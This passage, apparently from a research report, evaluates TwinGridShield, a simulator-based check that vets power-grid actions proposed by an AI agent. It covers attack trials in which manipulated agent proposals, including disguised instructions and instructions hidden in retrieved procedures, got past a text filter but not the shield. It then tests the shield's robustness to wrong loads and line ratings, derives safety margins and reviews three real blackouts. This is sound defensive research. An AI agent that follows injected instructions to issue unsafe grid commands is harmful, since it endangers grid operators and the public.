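The attack trials produced 421 unsafe proposals. A command format check stopped none, because all were well formed. A text filter for signs of manipulation let 210 through because it could not detect disguised instructions or those hidden in a retrieved procedure. TwinGridShield let none through, and it blocked no safe commands in the ordinary trials. Its median decision time was 0.18 milliseconds.

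The result of zero unsafe releases tests only the code, because Rafy labelled proposals safe or unsafe using the same DC model, grid state, ratings and limits that the shield used to decide. The shield's own calculation would reject any proposal labelled unsafe, so a release would have meant a programming error. Rafy acknowledges this and treats the experiments with a wrong model as the main evidence on robustness. The 84% is a setting of the generator and does not measure how easily an attacker could manipulate a language model.

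### Wrong loads and wrong ratings

For the next tests, Rafy kept the shield's original model but changed the grid used to judge whether each action was really safe. In one series, the true demand at each bus was above or below the measured value by a random amount, up to a set maximum. In the other, every line's true rating was the same percentage below its modelled rating. The table shows the share of truly unsafe actions that the shield accepted.

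| Size of the error | Measured loads wrong by up to this much | True ratings lower by this much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

The ratings did more harm because their errors all point the same way. If every true rating is 20% lower, every true loading is 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the predicted one. Load errors are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and they partly cancel on a line that serves several loads. If each of n equal, independent loads is wrong by a random amount between −δ and +δ, the flow they jointly cause has a typical relative error (a standard deviation) of

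δ / √(3n).

With δ = 20%, this is 11.5% for one load and 3.5% for 11 loads. About half of these errors are harmless because the flow is lower than the shield predicted.

This cancelling depends on the errors being independent, but a forecast that misses a heatwave underestimates demand almost everywhere. If true demand and generation were 20% higher throughout the grid, every flow would be 20% higher too, which is nearly as harmful as a 20% error in the ratings. The 5.63% is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a bad forecast.

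The shield never blocked a safe action in either series. It could not have, because the true ratings were lower than the modelled ones, so any action that broke the modelled limits also broke the true ones. If the true ratings had been higher than modelled, the shield would have blocked some safe actions.

The line ratings used in the experiment limit how far its percentages apply to other grids. The test network has no ratings suited to the experiment, so Rafy set each line's rating to 1.35 times its usual flow, or to 25 megawatts if that was higher. A line rated at 1.35 times its usual flow normally carries 74% of its rating. If the rating is 20% lower, the line carries 93% of it, and an 8% increase in flow brings the line to its limit. A grid with more spare capacity would have had fewer unsafe acceptances.

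Rafy also excluded trials in which the grid was already outside its true limits before the agent acted. At the 20% level, this removed 159 of 1,000 rating trials and 46 of 1,000 load trials. The exclusion makes sense for measuring errors in judging actions, but those 159 cases matter to an operator because a shield with the wrong ratings would probably have shown the grid as within its limits.

### How much margin the limit needs

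A lower loading limit can compensate for a known error in the ratings. Suppose a line's true rating is a share d below the modelled rating L. If the simulator predicts a flow f, the predicted loading is r = f / L, but the true one is

f / ((1 − d) L) = r / (1 − d).

The true loading is at most 1 only if r ≤ 1 − d, so the shield's limit must be no higher than 1 − d. If r = 0.9 and d = 0.2, the true loading is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, and the shield approves an action that overloads the line by 12.5%. It would need a limit of 0.8 to prevent such overloads.

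The flow may be wrong as well. If the true flow can be up to a share e above the prediction, the limit becomes

(1 − d) / (1 + e).

Errors of 5% in both give a limit of 0.90, and errors of 20% in both give 0.67.

When the model is correct, a margin causes false vetoes. With a limit of 0.8 and correct ratings, the check wrongly vetoes every action with a predicted loading between 0.8 and 1. On the three-bus network, the largest transfer that passes the check falls from 150 to 120 megawatts, and the largest that would survive the loss of line 1-3 falls from 60 to 48 megawatts, so the generator at bus 3 has to supply more.

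The number of false vetoes depends on how many proposals fall within that range. An agent with an activation threshold of 0.9 acts only when the grid is heavily loaded, so many of its useful actions may still leave the highest loading in that range. With a limit of 0.8, the shield would reject an action that lowers the highest loading from 0.95 to 0.85, even though the action makes the grid safer. To allow such actions, the shield would need the relaxed rule that accepts any improvement over doing nothing.

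The activation threshold needs the same correction. If true ratings are 20% below the modelled ones, a line with a modelled loading of 0.9 is already overloaded, and the agent acts too late. To start at a true loading of 0.9, the threshold has to be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Operators can reduce these drawbacks by applying a large margin only to lines with doubtful ratings, or by measuring the ratings better. Rafy also recommends checking that measurements are recent, which addresses the cause of some errors instead of allowing for them.

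### Ohio, August 2003

Official investigations of three blackouts show how such errors arise in control rooms. No AI agent was involved, but the operators relied on the same kinds of model that a shield would use.

On 14 August 2003, a cascade that began in Ohio cut off an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the regional reliability coordinator, MISO, was effectively without its state estimator and N-1 analysis for almost four hours beforehand. The trouble started with wrong information about which lines were in service:

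- 12:15: The state estimator produces a solution with a large error, because the model still includes a 230-kilovolt line that is out of service.
- 13:07: An analyst has corrected the line's status and obtained good results from both programs. He forgets to switch their automatic runs back on and goes to lunch.
- 14:02: The Stuart-Atlanta line in southern Ohio touches a tree and disconnects, but the model keeps it in service.
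- 14:40: Staff notice that the automatic runs are off and restart them. The estimator finds no solution.
- 15:09: An operator mistakenly tells the engineer that Stuart-Atlanta is in service.
- 15:29: MISO calls the neighbouring coordinator to check, and then corrects the model.
- 16:04: Both programs are running automatically again, about two minutes before the cascade.

The loss of the distant Stuart-Atlanta line did not significantly affect flows in the part of Ohio where the blackout began, but one wrong entry for its status stopped the analysis of the whole region.

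A thermal N-1 check with correct data could have warned the operators about an hour before the cascade. The investigators built a model of the eastern grid with more than 43,000 buses, matched it to measurements at over 1,500 places, and used it to simulate more than 800 possible losses. At 15:05, just before the utility FirstEnergy lost its Harding-Chamberlin line, none of these losses would have broken a limit. Just after the line failed, two of them would have pushed several lines above their emergency ratings.

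A check of present loadings alone would have missed the danger because the key 345-kilovolt lines were still within their normal ratings. FirstEnergy ran no N-1 analysis after losing the line. Its operators did not know the line was out because their alarm software had stopped working shortly after 14:14.

Even a correct N-1 check would not have predicted which lines failed next, because several of FirstEnergy's lines disconnected when they touched overgrown trees. Their true limits were in effect lower than the listed ones, as in Rafy's second series, but nobody knew by how much, so nobody could have set the right margin.

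After the alarm program stalled, the main server failed at 14:41 and its programs moved automatically to a backup. The alarm program was still stalled on the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. A fallback controller that takes over the agent's corrupted data could fail in the same way.

### The American Southwest, September 2011

On 8 September 2011, the loss of one 500-kilovolt line in Arizona led to a blackout for 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico within 11 minutes. The US energy regulator and the grid reliability standards body (FERC and NERC, 2012) found that the grid had not been N-1 secure beforehand, meaning able to withstand the loss of any single component. The two main routes into the blackout area were carrying only 59% and 78% of their official limits, so those limits were wrong for the grid's condition at the time.

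Much of the problem came from equipment missing from the models. Operators in the region did not consistently study equipment below 100 kilovolts. When the large line disconnected, about 12% of its flow moved onto a parallel 92-kilovolt network. Two transformers feeding that network overloaded and disconnected in less than 40 seconds. A neighbouring operator's thermal check could not have predicted these overloads if its model omitted the transformers, even if its equations were accurate.

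The regional coordinator's real-time model also gave the transformers half the impedance that its planning model did, which changed their calculated loading by about 16%. Such an error can make the check too strict on one path and too lenient on another. In the three-bus network at 120 megawatts, halving the reactance of line 1-2 in the model raises the predicted flow through bus 2 from 40 to 48 megawatts and lowers the predicted flow on line 1-3 from 80 to 72.

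One thermal check did give a warning. Forty-four minutes before the blackout began, an N-1 analysis run by the Imperial Irrigation District, which owned the transformers, showed that losing one transformer would load the other to about 139% of its normal rating. Protection would disconnect it at 127%. The operator did not see the result, and FERC and NERC doubt that seeing it would have changed anything, because the company normally waited for a loss before responding. That approach had worked on days with lower loading, when there was time to start a generator. This time there were only 40 seconds, which was too short. A shield that acts every five minutes would also have had to act before the loss.

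Another operator in the area, the Western Area Power Administration's Lower Colorado office, lost its N-1 analysis more than half an hour before the blackout because its state estimator stopped converging. The office did not tell anyone. The regional coordinator's own analysis showed limit violations in that area, but the coordinator did not know it needed to pass them on. A shield that loses its simulator should therefore switch to a fallback and alert someone who still has a working simulator.

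### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), an expert panel's report for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as Europe's first blackout caused by overvoltage. A thermal check would not have helped prevent it.

In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage on the European grid twice began to oscillate. Operators reduced the flow from Spain to France and, according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), switched in 11 lines in Spain. These measures calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage, which was still within the permitted range at that point, according to Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025).

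The voltage rose because the lines were less heavily loaded. A high-voltage line produces reactive power simply by being switched on, and the current flowing through it consumes some. The surplus is approximately

BV² − XI²

where V is the voltage, I the current, X the line's reactance and B its susceptance, a measure of how much reactive power the line produces at a given voltage. Suppose a line produces 60 megavars and also consumes 60 at its present current. If the current halves, the consumption falls to 15 and the surplus is 45 megavars, which pushes the voltage up.

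A shield that checks only loading would probably have approved this switching, and might have ranked it above doing nothing, because closing lines spreads the power over more paths and usually lowers ρₘₐₓ. The operators had good reason to switch, since the oscillations were also dangerous, but a thermal check measures neither the benefit of the switching nor its harm.

Adding a voltage limit to the check might not have been enough. At 12:32:57, overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer near Granada that was delivering 355 megawatts. The voltage on its 400-kilovolt side was 417.9 kilovolts, below Spain's upper limit of 435. The check would have passed this voltage as safe even if an AC power flow had predicted it exactly. The simulator would have needed the power station's protection settings to predict the disconnection.

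The simulator would also have needed an accurate model of how power stations respond to voltage. Many wind and solar plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, which keeps their reactive power proportional to their output regardless of the voltage. If such a plant absorbs 50 megavars at full output and then halves its production, it absorbs only 25, and the voltage rises further. ENTSO-E also found that some conventional power stations did not provide the voltage support expected of them. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), says it assumed in its daily calculations that all of them met their legal obligations. A simulation based on that assumption overestimates how well the grid can hold its voltage down.

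Lusa's *Portugal* (2025) reports that regional coordination centres had judged the Iberian grid "N-1 safe" the day before the blackout, and the trade publication Digital Substation says that it still passed the next morning. Red Eléctrica argues that the events went far beyond the N-1 criterion. Whether or not that is right, an N-1 study that assumes every other generator stays connected could not have revealed a chain of overvoltage disconnections.

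After the Granada transformer disconnected, another 727 megawatts disconnected at 12:33:16 and 928 more a second later. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the transformer disconnected, Spain had lost its AC connections to France and Morocco. Operators had no time to connect the remaining shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, because they had to switch them by hand. Automatic load shedding ran in Spain and Portugal but could not stop the collapse. It cuts off customers when generation falls short, which reduces the current in the lines but does not lower the voltage.

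Simulators could cover this kind of failure by modelling the seconds after a disturbance together with the protection equipment. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) develops a voltage security assessment that includes protection. Such a model needs accurate settings from every power station, and ENTSO-E found that many of these settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Solar installations below 1 megawatt also make this modelling harder because they disconnected in large numbers during the collapse. According to Digital Substation, local grid operators could not see the output of these installations in real time.
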